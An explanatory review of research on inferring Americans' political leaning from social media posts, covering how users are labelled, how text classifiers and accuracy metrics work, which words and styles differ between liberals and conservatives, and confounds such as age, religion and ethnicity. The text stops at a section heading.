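# Inferring political leaning from social media text: the predictors, their reliability and the limits of the labels

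## What "political leaning" means and how researchers label users

"Political leaning" here means a person's position on a left-right scale or between two parties, as someone else estimates it from data about them, such as their social media posts. The estimate usually comes from a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, usually either liberal and conservative or Democrat and Republican. Most of the research concerns Americans on Twitter (now X), so the classes come from a two-party system and fit poorly where voters choose among six or seven parties.

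Campaigns want the estimate because it lets them choose whom to address. Parties used to aim broadcast messages at whole groups, such as the residents of one place or the viewers of one programme, but social media gave them data on individuals (Haq, Braud and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey on Computational Politics*). Marketers have similar reasons. Pollsters and political scientists want it because fewer and fewer people answer surveys, and tweets are plentiful but Twitter never required users to give even their age or gender. Barberá (2016) pointed out in *Less is more?* that without such traits, researchers cannot weight a sample of tweets as pollsters weight a survey, or look only at the registered members of one party during a primary.

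### Four things one label can stand for

A predicted label is the political leaning that a classifier assigns to a person, and it may stand for any of four things. Party identification is the party that people say they belong to or feel close to. Ideological self-placement is where they put themselves between liberal and conservative. Policy views are what they want done about issues such as taxes, abortion or immigration. Vote choice is the candidate they voted for in a particular election, if any.

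A hypothetical retired teacher in rural Oklahoma has thought of herself as a Democrat since her first election. She calls herself conservative, mostly because of her church. She wants more public money for schools and for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, and in 2024 she voted for Donald Trump. Researchers would label her a Democrat if they measured party identification, a conservative if they measured ideology, something like a liberal if they measured economic policy views, and a Republican if they measured votes. All four labels would be correct, so whether a classifier that labels her "conservative" has made an error depends on which of these it was meant to predict.

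Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, surveyed 5,393 US adults in the second half of 2025 and grouped them by party and self-described ideology. Counting independents who lean toward a party, 26% of adults were conservative Republicans, 19% were moderate or liberal Republicans, 20% were liberal Democrats and 25% were moderate or conservative Democrats. The other 10% fitted none of these groups. More than half of Democrats did not call themselves liberal, so "Democrat" is a poor synonym for "liberal". These figures overstate how many people resemble the teacher, because they combine moderates with people whose ideology is the opposite of the one usually associated with their party.

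People's votes don't always match their ideology either. Among the 28% of adults whom Shearer and colleagues call Connectors, people active in community life more than in politics, conservatives outnumber liberals by two to one (42% to 21%), yet Trump led Kamala Harris by only 44% to 38%. Many people also have no vote to use as a label. In the least engaged group, which makes up 31% of adults, 56% said they had not voted in 2024. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites the political scientists Ellis and Stimson for the claim that many Americans associate the word "conservative" with "religious". If that is right, people can call themselves conservative and still want a larger government.

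### Where the reference labels come from

To train or test a classifier, researchers need some users whose leaning they already know. The leaning that a study takes as true is its reference label. Researchers can get these labels in several ways, each of which covers a different part of the public.

The easiest way to label users is to accept the political leaning they state themselves. According to Barberá, a 2011 study by Pennacchiotti and Popescu used 10,000 people who had added themselves to a public directory of Democrats and Republicans on Twitter. Other researchers search profile descriptions for political words. Fewer than 5% of users clearly state a preference online, according to an estimate by Priante and colleagues that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite, and those who do are very likely to be activists. The method leaves out people who are undecided, uninterested in politics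 or unwilling to share their views.

Researchers can also label users by whom they follow. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues built a set of users labeled this way to compare with earlier work. They counted users as liberal if they followed all of Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden, Cory Booker and John Kerry and none of four conservatives, Marco Rubio, Ted Cruz, Rand Paul and Ben Carson. Users who followed all four conservatives and none of the liberals counted as conservative. The rule yielded 7,417 liberals and 6,234 conservatives. It excludes most of the journalists and curious opponents who follow both sides, but it also excludes anyone who follows only three of the four or follows no senators. Labels based on retweets of partisan hashtags work similarly and are also biased toward politically attentive users.

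On platforms with topical forums, especially Reddit, researchers can treat regular posting in a forum for conservatives as a sign that the user is conservative. This method covers people who never write a profile. It misses people who discuss politics only in politically mixed forums or not at all, and it mislabels visitors who come to argue unless the researcher can remove them.

Some users also post their results from voting-advice quizzes, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat or the American site iSideWith, which show which parties or candidates come closest to their answers on policy questions. Of all the public signs of political leaning, these results come closest to policy views. However, this method covers only people who enjoy political quizzes and did not mind their result, and the result depends on which questions the quiz's makers chose.

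A more careful method is to ask users about their politics directly. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues paid 3,938 American Twitter users three dollars each to fill in a questionnaire and give their account name. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers checked that the accounts were genuine and downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each. Surveys linked to accounts capture moderates and people who never mention politics, whom labels based on public signs mostly miss. They still leave out anyone unwilling to give an account name, and paid volunteers are also an unusual sample. About two thirds of the participants in this study were women, and their average age was 31. The researchers also removed 399 participants, one in ten, who had chosen "Apathetic" or "Other" instead of a point on the scale.

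Researchers can label users without asking them about their politics by matching their accounts to voter records. Many American states publish who has registered to vote, and some also publish the party they registered with. Barberá collected geotagged tweets from July 2013 to May 2014, identified about 1.76 million users in 15 states, and looked for each one in files covering 77 million registered voters. He accepted a match only when first name, last name, county and state agreed exactly and identified one person, using the postal code to break ties. He matched 233,132 users, or 13.2%, with state rates ranging from 9.5% in North Carolina to 17.2% in Ohio.

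The other 87% are not a random sample of users. They include unregistered people, people with common names and people who tweet under a pseudonym. In a separate random sample of 250,000 American users, 44% gave no first name that appears in the government's list of baby names. Users who never share their location were excluded before matching. Barberá suspected that members of minority groups might be easier to match because fewer people share their names. Even for matched users, party registration is a legal status, sometimes decades old, that can differ from the party a person now feels close to.

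Finally, a researcher can pay people to read an account and judge its owner's leaning. In principle this works for any user, but it works best for those who talk about politics, because readers need evidence to judge from. The label records a reader's impression, which may not match the user's actual leaning. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues raised this objection to the crowd workers' labels that Cohen and Ruths used in 2013 for their hardest cases. A classifier trained on such labels may reproduce the readers' stereotypes of how liberals and conservatives write.

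### How a text classifier works

Once users are labeled, the researcher combines each user's posts and counts how often each word in the vocabulary appears, so that each user is represented by a list of word counts. Very rare and very common words are of little help. Barberá kept only those that more than 1% and fewer than 90% of his users had written, which left 34,092. Many studies also adjust the counts with TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a user writes a word by a measure of how rare the word is across all users. Haq and colleagues list it among the most common tools in the field.

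The program then fits a weight to each word. In logistic regression, the method Barberá used, the estimated probability that a user is conservative is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where x₁ is the user's count for the first word, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. A positive weight pushes the estimate toward "conservative" and a negative one toward "liberal". During training the program adjusts the weights until the probabilities agree as well as possible with the reference labels. With tens of thousands of words it could do this by memorising accidents, such as one conservative's fondness for a particular football club, and so Barberá added a penalty on large weights, which shrinks those of uninformative words toward zero. If p passes a threshold, usually one half, the predicted label is "conservative".

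A classifier must be tested on users it has not seen. Barberá set aside a random 20% of his users, trained on the rest, and compared predicted with reference labels in the held-out group. Holding out whole users matters because a classifier can score well by recognising a person whose posts appear in both the training and test sets. The test can only measure agreement with the reference label, so a classifier trained and tested on labels from follower lists estimates who follows Ted Cruz, even if its output is called political leaning.

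### Scoring the result

Suppose a classifier labels 100 held-out users, of whom 30 are conservative and 70 liberal by the reference label.

| Reference label | Predicted conservative | Predicted liberal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Liberal | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 24 plus 56 out of 100, or 80%. Precision for conservatives is the share of predicted conservatives who are conservative, 24 of 38, or 63%. Recall is the share of actual conservatives whom the classifier found, 24 of 30, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.71 for conservatives and 0.85 for liberals. Researchers often report the average of the two, 0.78.

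Calculating the AUC requires the underlying probabilities as well as the table. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen conservative a higher probability of being conservative than it gives a randomly chosen liberal. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 possible pairs of a conservative and a liberal. If the conservative has the higher probability in 1,785 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever the sizes of the classes.

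Accuracy has no such fixed floor. A program that labelled all 100 users liberal would be right 70 times, so the classifier's 80% is an improvement of ten points. Comparing it with a coin toss would suggest thirty, but that comparison is right only when the two classes are equal in size. Barberá therefore compared each result with the share of the largest class, which for party was "unaffiliated". Some of his simpler models, such as those that used only emoji, failed to beat that baseline for some traits.

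The chance that a single label is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of a population that belongs to a class. If the same classifier is given 50 conservatives and 50 liberals and again identifies 80% of each group correctly, it labels 40 conservatives and 10 liberals "conservative", so its precision is 80%. Its precision was 63% when 30 of the 100 people were conservatives.

### How many people post about politics

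All these methods depend on people writing something, and most write little in public. *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* (Tomasik and Shearer, 2026) reports that 26% of US adults had publicly posted, shared or commented about news in the past week, while 56% had chatted about it or shared it privately. That question covered all news, so the share for politics alone may well be lower. Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* (2025) reports a June 2025 poll of 1,000 adults in which 8% said they often engaged in political discussion on social media and 33% said they occasionally did.

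Pew Research Center surveyed 10,287 adult internet users in March 2024 for *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*. Of those who used X, 65% did not post there at all, and 24% posted at least a little about politics. Since about a quarter of adults used X, roughly 6% of all adults posted about politics there. Among X users who posted but never about politics, 42% gave the wish to avoid criticism or harassment as a reason. Among those who did post about politics, 54% of Republicans said a major reason was that their views were welcome there, compared with 33% of Democrats.

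People who post about politics tend to be more partisan. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used data from the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, and measured polarization as the gap between how warmly respondents rated the two parties. The most polarized respondents posted the most about politics on Facebook and Twitter/X in both 2020 and 2024, although political posting fell at every level of polarization between those years.

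The partisan balance among posters can also change much faster than the balance among users. When Törnberg weighted Twitter/X users by how often they said they posted, Democratic voters led by about 45 points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a modest majority, although the user base as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Among people who voted for one of the two parties, guessing "Democrat" for every post would have been right about 72% of the time in 2020 and less than half the time in 2024.

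## Words, hashtags and writing habits that differ between liberals and conservatives

A text classifier can separate liberals from conservatives only as far as they write differently. They may do so because they choose different subjects, want readers to know which side they are on, have different readers in mind, or have habits they don't notice. The reason matters because people who never post about politics give a classifier no partisan subjects or hashtags to use, only their habits and social circle.

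### Subjects, names, readers and habits

Democrats and Republicans in Congress differ in the subjects they raise and in the names they use for the same subject. Hemphill, Culotta and Heston (2016), in *#Polar Scores*, collected the hashtags that 473 accounts of members of Congress used between April and September 2012. Democrats used #equalpay to tweet about equal pay for women, a subject Republicans hardly mentioned. Both parties tweeted about Barack Obama's health insurance law, but Democrats wrote #aca, after its official name, the Affordable Care Act, while Republicans wrote #obamacare or #fullrepeal. Parties coordinate such names because a name can imply an argument. In Senate speeches on tax from 1999 and 2000, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found Republicans attacking the "death tax" and Democrats defending the same tax as the "estate tax".

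Other words mainly declare a side. The hashtag #tcot stands for "top conservatives on Twitter", and "RINO", for "Republican in name only", is an insult for party members the writer considers too moderate. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found that very conservative users stood out for tags such as #tcot and #pjnet, the tag of a conservative activist network, and very liberal users for issue words such as "racism", "feminism" and "transgender". They suggest that conservatives, a minority on Twitter in 2016, used the tags to find one another. If so, the habit may have changed since, because X has lost a significant part of its liberal-leaning audience, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*.

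People also come to write like those they talk to. Sociolinguists have long known this about speech. In an undergraduate thesis, *Linguistic Feature Spread in Online Social Networks*, Ygartua (2018) found it on Twitter too, where several features of informal writing varied with a user's social circle. Friends often share their politics, so a spelling that spreads among friends can predict party even if it has nothing to do with politics.

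Psychologists are more interested in writing habits. *Ideological Differences in Language Use* (Sterling, 2016) describes style as how people write rather than what they write about, and as unintentional and difficult to change. Theories of personality predict which habits should differ. If conservatives tolerate uncertainty less well than liberals, for example, they should use words such as "always" and "never" more often. Politicians' posts are poor evidence for this kind of claim because the politicians often have little say in them. Sterling interviewed 37 congressional offices, and 23 reported that the member had very little direct influence on the posts. Only three reported that the member alone wrote them. Sterling also found that ideology predicted legislators' words less well in floor speeches than in tweets and Facebook posts, so word choice depends on the setting as well as the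 person.

It can be hard to tell whether a difference in wording comes from writing habits or from the subject being discussed. Stanford News (2019) reported that after mass shootings, Democrats on Twitter were more likely than Republicans to write "need to", "should", "have to" and "must" in calls for political action. This could reflect temperament, but people who want new gun laws also have more to demand after a shooting than people who oppose them.

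### How researchers find the distinctive words

Researchers score every word for how partisan it is, because someone who read a few thousand timelines and listed the words that seemed partisan would list the ones they expected. Monroe and colleagues compared the common scoring methods on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, a debate familiar enough for readers to judge whether the resulting word lists make sense.

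Let y_D be the number of times Democrats use a word and n_D the number of words they use altogether, so that f_D = y_D / n_D is the word's share of Democratic speech. Define f_R in the same way for Republicans. The simplest reasonable score is the difference in proportions:

f_D − f_R

This score favours common words, because chance produces larger gaps between the parties for these words. In the abortion speeches, it made "to" and "my" look Democratic and "the" and "of" look Republican. Many researchers delete such function words beforehand, but Monroe and colleagues object that this also removes "her", which is clearly political in a debate on abortion.

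The odds ratio compares the two sides by division instead:

[f_D / (1 − f_D)] / [f_R / (1 − f_R)]

The odds ratio favours rare words. The odds that a Republican senator would use the word "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby", although "baby" is the informative word. If one party never uses a word, the ratio is infinite. Taking the logarithm makes the score symmetric between the parties, and adding a small number such as 0.5 to every count removes the infinities, but obscure words still rank highest.

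Monroe and colleagues recommend a log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. A prior is what the researcher assumes before looking at the data, and here it works like a quantity of imaginary text added to each party's speech:

δ = log[(y_D + α) / (n_D + α₀ − y_D − α)] − log[(y_R + α) / (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α)]

The number α is how often the word occurs in the imaginary text, and α₀ is the length of that text. Monroe and colleagues set α in proportion to the word's frequency in Senate speech on all topics, so that both parties start out using every word at the normal rate and only a good deal of real evidence can pull them apart. They then divide δ by its standard error, to give a z-score:

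z = δ / √[1 / (y_D + α) + 1 / (y_R + α)]

With this score and an imaginary text of 500 words per party per day, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top twenty Republican words, and the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" entered.

*Twitter Language Use Reflects Psychological Differences between Democrats and Republicans* (Sylwester and Purver, 2015) compared followers of the two parties' official accounts in June 2014. Its word counts show why the standard error matters. "Benghazi" is the Libyan city where militants killed the American ambassador in 2012, and Republicans blamed the Obama administration for the attack. "Bridgegate" was a scandal around a Republican governor, and a "birther" is someone who believes Obama was born abroad. The z-scores below are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios, without a prior.

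| Word | Uses by Republican followers | Uses by Democratic followers | Odds ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| benghazi | 1,842 | 446 | 3.9 (Republican) | 25.9 |
| god | 7,561 | 5,153 | 1.4 (Republican) | 18.5 |
| bridgegate | 32 | 113 | 3.7 (Democratic) | 6.5 |
| birther | 5 | 31 | 6.5 (Democratic) | 3.9 |

"Birther" has the highest odds ratio but the lowest z-score, because it was used only 36 times. A prior of ten imaginary uses on each side would cut its ratio of Democratic to Republican uses from 6.2 to 2.7, but would barely change the ratio for "benghazi", from 4.13 to 4.06.

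The best score also depends on its purpose. Hemphill and colleagues wanted hashtags that would predict a member's party. For this, the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a tag's use departs from what would be expected if party made no difference, was more accurate on average than a log-odds ratio without a prior (95.4% against 91.8%). They gave Republican tags a plus sign and Democratic tags a minus sign. The tag #4jobs scored +129.7 and #aca scored −111.0, while #jobs scored close to zero because both parties used it. The tag #obamacare was the third most frequent Republican hashtag but ranked only fifteenth by chi-squared, since some Democrats also used it.

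### Why a share of uses is not a probability about a person

In the Sylwester and Purver counts, about 81% of the uses of "benghazi" and 59% of the uses of "god" came from Republican followers. These percentages describe uses, and one person can account for many of them, so the 81% is not the chance that a person who writes "Benghazi" is a Republican. Hemphill and colleagues found an extreme case in Tim Griffin, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, who put #ar2, the tag of his district, in 967 tweets. A count of uses would have made #ar2 one of the most Republican hashtags in America. The study solved this problem by recording only whether each member of Congress had ever used a tag.

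The percentage also doesn't apply to people who never write the word. "Benghazi" appeared 2,288 times in the tweets that Sylwester and Purver collected from 10,759 users, so at least 78% of the users never wrote it in those tweets. The classifier has to rely on other evidence for them.

Whether most uses of a word come from Republicans or Democrats also depends on how many of each are in the sample. Sylwester and Purver took almost equal numbers from each party. If 30% of their users had been Republican followers, and each group had used each word at the same rate, Republicans would have accounted for 64% of the uses of "benghazi" but only 39% of the uses of "god". Most uses of "god" would then have come from Democrats instead of Republicans.

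Monroe and colleagues make a related objection to scoring words by how well they predict party. They say this reverses the actual process, since party influences word choice but word choice doesn't plausibly influence party. The objection is strong in their setting, where each senator's party is already known. Labelling an unknown user does require inferring party from words, but that inference also requires the base rate of each party among the people being labelled, which a list of partisan words doesn't include.

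### Followers of the two parties in 2014

Sylwester and Purver tested whether the psychological differences that questionnaires find between liberals and conservatives also appear in ordinary tweets. They collected the followers of three official Republican accounts and three Democratic ones, dropped anyone who followed both parties, and drew 17,000 users from each side at random. They took up to 200 of each user's latest tweets, on any subject. After removing private accounts and cleaning the data, they had 5,373 Democratic followers with 457,372 tweets and 5,386 Republican followers with 466,386 tweets.

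Ranked by difference in proportions, the most Republican word stems included "obama" (11,242 uses by Republican followers to 3,514 by Democratic followers), "tcot" (4,099 to 450), "god", "obamacare" and "america". The most Democratic included "love" (19,732 uses by Democratic followers to 16,778 by Republican followers), "lol", "feel", "happy" and two swear words. The Republican list is largely political, while the Democratic list consists of everyday words that Democratic followers used slightly more often. Republican followers wrote 76% of the uses of "obama", presumably mostly to criticise him, and Democratic followers wrote only 54% of the uses of "love".

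A second list, which ranks words by the share of uses that come from each side after adding 50 to every count, includes rarer words. The Republican words included "rino", "bho" (Obama's initials), "cloture" and "lerner", after a tax official whom Republicans accused of bias. The Democratic words included "cheney", but also "kenya", "delhi", "biafra", "arsenal" and the British spelling "favourite". Some of the Democrats' followers were probably not Americans, and following the party does not make a foreigner a Democrat in the sense that American pollsters use the word. The Democratic list also reflected the 2014 World Cup, which was under way when Sylwester and Purver collected the tweets.

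They measured style with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as religion, anxiety or swearing. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which party a user followed. Each figure in the table is the factor by which the odds of following the named party rise when a category's share of a user's words increases by one percentage point.

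| Category | 10,758 users | 4,040 users, outliers removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I", "me", "mine" | 1.11 (Democratic) | 1.10 (Democratic) |
| "we", "us", "our" | 1.14 (Republican) | 1.44 (Republican) |
| Swear words | 1.20 (Democratic) | 1.84 (Democratic) |
| Positive emotion | 1.05 (Democratic) | 1.14 (Democratic) |
| Anxiety | 1.35 (Democratic) | dropped |
| Feeling | 1.16 (Democratic) | dropped |
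| Religion | 1.15 (Republican) | dropped |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 1.10 (Republican) | dropped |

Even the largest of these effects is modest. For a user equally likely to follow either party, one more swear word per hundred words, which is a large increase, raises the chance of following the Democrats to about 65% in the smaller sample. The result for tentative words goes against the idea that conservatives avoid uncertainty. Words about achievement, certainty and death made no detectable difference.

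There are two columns because the first model fitted the data badly. The chance of following the Democrats rose with the use of "I" until such words made up about 17% of a user's words, and then fell. Sylwester and Purver suspected outliers, so they removed every user who was more than three interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third on any category. The new model, based on the remaining 4,040 of the 10,758 users, fitted.

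Sylwester and Purver defend the loss of users as reasonable if about 5% were outliers on each category. But 5% on each of twelve categories adds up to 60% only if hardly anyone was an outlier on more than one. More likely, most people write almost no words in some categories, so the middle half of users covers a very narrow range near zero and a person who tweets Bible verses falls far outside it. The results for religion fit this explanation. When Sylwester and Purver reran the model with all twelve categories on the smaller sample, the estimated effect of religious words grew from 0.14 to 0.23 on the log-odds scale, but its standard error grew sixfold. Religion probably dropped out because the rule had removed the most religious writers, not because the parties had stopped differing. The results for "I", "we", swearing and positive emotion held in both analyses, so they are safer, though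 they describe a sample without its more unusual members.

### Users who placed themselves on a scale

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues compared users who had placed themselves on a seven-point political scale in a survey, and adjusted for age and gender. Correlations between a word group and a user's side run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Between very conservative and very liberal users, the strongest correlation was 0.249, for a group of words including "god", "pray" and "blessed" that conservatives used more. Family words such as "mom" and "son" also leaned conservative (0.127). The strongest correlation with the liberal side was 0.236, for words such as "weird", "creepy" and "horrible". Anxiety words (0.175), adverbs (0.164) and conjunctions (0.161) also leaned liberal.

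These correlations are too weak to predict much about an individual. Religious words had the strongest, at 0.249, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people at opposite ends of the scale (0.249 squared is about 0.06). Between moderately conservative and moderately liberal users, the correlation for religious words was 0.108, which accounts for about 1%. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues interpret the liberals' adverbs and conjunctions as evidence of more nuanced and complex posts. But the most common words in those categories were "just", "so", "and" and "but", which are as much a sign of chatty writing as of complex thought.

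Political words also made up a smaller share of what moderates wrote (0.36%) than of what very conservative and very liberal users wrote (0.76%). Among users whom Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had labelled by the politicians they followed, the share was 2.64% for conservatives and 2.95% for liberals. The progressive hashtag #p2 and the conservative #tcot both helped to distinguish the two extremes, taken together, from moderates. Much of the vocabulary that seems to belong to the left or the right is therefore typical of people who care about politics.

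Some evidence on word use comes from outside the American two-party system. *Japanese conservative messages propagate to moderate users better than their liberal counterparts* compares the nouns and adjectives used by 5,000 very active conservative accounts, 5,000 liberal ones and 5,000 from a random sample of users. The conservatives' and liberals' vocabularies resembled each other more than either resembled that of the random users. The conservatives' adjectives were closer than the liberals' to those of the random users.

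The largest American comparison, *Political Psycholinguistics* (Sterling, Jost and Bonneau, 2020), covers nearly 25,000 Twitter users. It tested 27 predictions from earlier psychology using 32 dictionaries, which are lists of words that stand for a trait or concern. Liberals and conservatives differed significantly in 23 cases. Liberals used more words about benevolence, while conservatives used more words about threat, power, tradition, security, certainty, anger and anxiety. Ideological extremity also made a difference in 17 cases; for example, people at both extremes swore more than moderates. An earlier version of the work, which Sterling presented in 2016, found significant differences in only 14 of 28 tests, 13 of them in the predicted direction. Very small differences can be statistically significant in a sample of nearly 25,000, so the number of significant results is a poor guide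 to how well any of these words would identify a person's political leaning.

Two of Sterling and colleagues' results contradict earlier ones. Sylwester and Purver found that swearing predicted following the Democrats, but Sterling and colleagues tie it to extremity. Anxiety words leaned liberal both for Sylwester and Purver and for Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, but conservative for Sterling and colleagues. The contents of the dictionaries may partly explain these differences. In the survey sample, the most frequent word in the LIWC anxiety category was "awkward", which usually refers to embarrassment, not fear.

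The direction of a difference can change even within one study. *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse* examines words linked to moral concerns such as harm, fairness and authority. Among citizens with little political sophistication, liberals used more words about harm than conservatives did, but among the most sophisticated, conservatives used more. Unexpectedly, liberal members of Congress used more words about group loyalty and purity than conservative members. Follow-up analyses suggested that the two sides were using similar words to emphasise different policies, which dictionary-based word counts cannot detect.

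### Capitals, punctuation and replies

Users in left-leaning and right-leaning Twitter communities differ in more than the subjects they discuss. In *Non-lexical Features Encode Political Affiliation on Twitter*, Tatman, Stewart and colleagues (2017) found robust differences in how often the two groups used capital letters and punctuation, and in the share of their tweets that were retweets or replies. The differences were not large enough to train an accurate classifier.

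Sylwester and Purver had measured some similar habits and found that the median Republican follower mentioned other accounts 0.79 times per tweet, compared with 0.73 for the median Democratic follower. Unlike Tatman and colleagues, they found no significant difference in retweeting. Communities differ in more than their politics, and punctuation and other informal habits can spread from friend to friend, so a difference between two communities may not be a difference between liberals and conservatives in general.

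When Sylwester and Purver counted unstemmed words, "the" separated the parties more than any other, with Republicans using it more. They connect this to conservatives' respect for authority, because phrases such as "the lord", "the government" and "the law" were common. But "the" also came out as Republican when Monroe and colleagues scored abortion speeches by difference in proportions, and they treat that result as an artefact of the word's frequency. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues offer another explanation. In their survey sample, people at both political extremes used articles such as "the" more than moderates did, which they consider typical of political tweets. The Republican followers in Sylwester and Purver's 2014 data tweeted a great deal about politics, and this alone could have produced more uses of "the".

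### The dispute over positive emotion

Sylwester and Purver found that positive emotion words predicted following the Democrats, before and after they removed outliers. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues instead found that very conservative users wrote more positive emotion words than very liberal ones (a correlation of 0.145) and more words expressing joy (0.152). Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, linked the survey answers of 1,901 people, not all of them American, to their Twitter accounts. After adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, they also found that more conservative people used more positive emotion words and fewer negative ones. Sterling and colleagues, however, found more negative emotion among conservatives.

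In these studies, whether conservatives look more or less cheerful than liberals varies with how researchers chose and labelled their users. Conservatives look less cheerful in Sylwester and Purver's study, which used people who followed a party, and in Sterling's 2016 version of the later study, which estimated ideology with Barberá's method, based on the political accounts a person follows. They look more cheerful in the studies by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues and by Mosleh and colleagues, which asked people about their politics.

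One explanation is that the two kinds of sample write about different things. People who follow a party tweet about politics, and in 2014 the political tweets of Republican followers were largely complaints about a Democratic president. Sylwester and Purver wondered whether the result would have changed shortly after a Republican victory. The survey users were tweeting under the same president, but political words were a small part of what they wrote, and an ordinary conservative's tweets about family, church and birthdays may well be cheerful. Republicans' mood may also depend more on events, since *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* reports that Republicans are more sensitive than Democrats to the political climate.

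The results for emotion words depend partly on which words the dictionaries count. In the survey study, the joy words included "god" and "birthday", so some of the conservatives' joy score was religious language counted a second time. The LIWC category for positive emotion includes "love", "lol" and "great". Among the party followers, "love" and "lol" leaned Democratic and "great" leaned Republican, so the total depends on which of these words are more common in a sample. Age may also affect the comparison, because the use of "lol" varies with age and Sylwester and Purver did not adjust for age, while both survey studies did.

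These differences in word use don't show who is happier. In American surveys, conservatives report greater satisfaction with life than liberals, even when age, education, marital status and income are controlled for. *Do conservatives really have better mental well-being than liberals?* (Schaffner, Hershewe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the gap in self-rated mental health comes from conservatives' reaction to the term "mental health". A classifier trained on party followers will learn to treat cheerful words as a sign of Democratic leaning, but among ordinary users they are probably a sign of Republican leaning.

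### Age, gender, religion, region and ethnicity

Many of these words would differ between liberals and conservatives even if politics had no influence on how people write. In the survey sample, very conservative users were older (35.1 years on average) and more often male (44%) than the sample as a whole. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues adjusted for age and gender when they listed each side's words. Sylwester and Purver did not, although they note that earlier research had linked the use of "I" and "me" to gender, age and depression. Their most stable result, that Democratic followers write "I" more often, may therefore partly reflect a younger or more female group of followers.

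Monroe and colleagues show that word choice can differ greatly by gender within a single party. Among Democratic senators speaking about abortion, women tended to refer to "a woman" and men to "a mother". Democrats overall favored "woman" and Republicans favored "mother", so a score that ignored gender would have placed male Democrats somewhat closer to the Republicans.

Region creates similar errors. Hemphill and colleagues also tried Wordfish, a program that places politicians on a scale using only their words, not their parties. Eight of the ten hashtags it placed furthest toward the conservative end were names of places, such as #ar2, as were seven of the ten furthest toward the liberal end. The largest difference it found between the members' tweets was where the members came from. Among the moderates in the American survey sample, a group of words about British television leaned liberal,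 which may reflect taste more than policy.

Ethnicity and education are harder to rule out as explanations, because few of the word studies adjust for them. In the survey sample, spellings such as "kno", "abt", "tht" and "ion" (for "I don't") leaned very conservative when the analysis adjusted only for age and gender. Several of these are common in the informal online writing of Black Americans, most of whom vote Democratic. A classifier that learned this pattern from a mostly white sample could label many Black Democrats as conservative. Some of these spellings might also be more common among people with less schooling. Mosleh and colleagues did adjust for ethnicity, education and income, which makes their result on emotion words more convincing than most.

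Religion is harder to adjust for. Church words are the strongest conservative signal in the survey sample, and if many Americans take "conservative" to mean partly "religious", adjusting for religion would also remove some of the ideology. The retired teacher in Oklahoma, a conservative Democrat, might post mostly about the choir and the parish supper. A classifier would probably label her conservative on that evidence, which would match her ideology but not her party.

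Researchers who study how politics affects language should remove the influence of age, gender and region, but those who only want accurate labels have a reason to keep it. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues deliberately did not match their groups by age and gender for prediction, because demographic differences help predict political leaning. The predicted label then depends partly on what kind of person usually holds an opinion, so a young, secular Republican or an old, devout Democrat is more likely than others to be mislabeled.

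## How accurately classifiers label declared partisans and ordinary users

*Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) found reported accuracies from 66% to 97% for thirteen well-known methods of sorting Twitter users by their politics. Much of that spread comes from which users the researchers tested, because people who name their party in their profile are easier to label than people who seldom mention politics. Campaigns and pollsters want labels for both groups, but most of the published figures are for people who are easy to label.

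### Early results on committed partisans

In 2010, Rao and colleagues tested a classifier that labeled 1,000 users as Democrats or Republicans. It was right 82% of the time when it used words and short phrases, and 63% when it used habits such as emoticons and ellipses. Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme (2014) list this result and several later ones in *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications*.

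A year later Conover and colleagues did much better with 1,000 users found through partisan hashtags. A classifier that used the full text of the tweets labelled 79% of the users correctly. One that used only the hashtags reached 91%, presumably because most of the other words had nothing to do with politics. Their best result, 95%, came from the retweet network. People mostly retweet their own side, so the network separates into two dense clusters, and a user's cluster usually matches the user's party.

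Pennacchiotti and Popescu (2011), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Twitter User Classification*, drew 10,338 people from the party directories, half from each party. Their language features included the 200 words most typical of each party, the topics a user wrote about, and the user's sentiment towards names such as Ronald Reagan. Their network features recorded whether a user followed, replied to or retweeted accounts that one party's members favoured. Accuracy was 77% with the language features alone, 86% with the network features alone, and 89% with all the features.

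The users in Conover's study had joined partisan conversations, and those in Pennacchiotti and Popescu's had signed up to a party list, so neither result is a good guide to how accurately a classifier would label someone who rarely tweets about politics.

### Politicians, declared partisans and "modest" users

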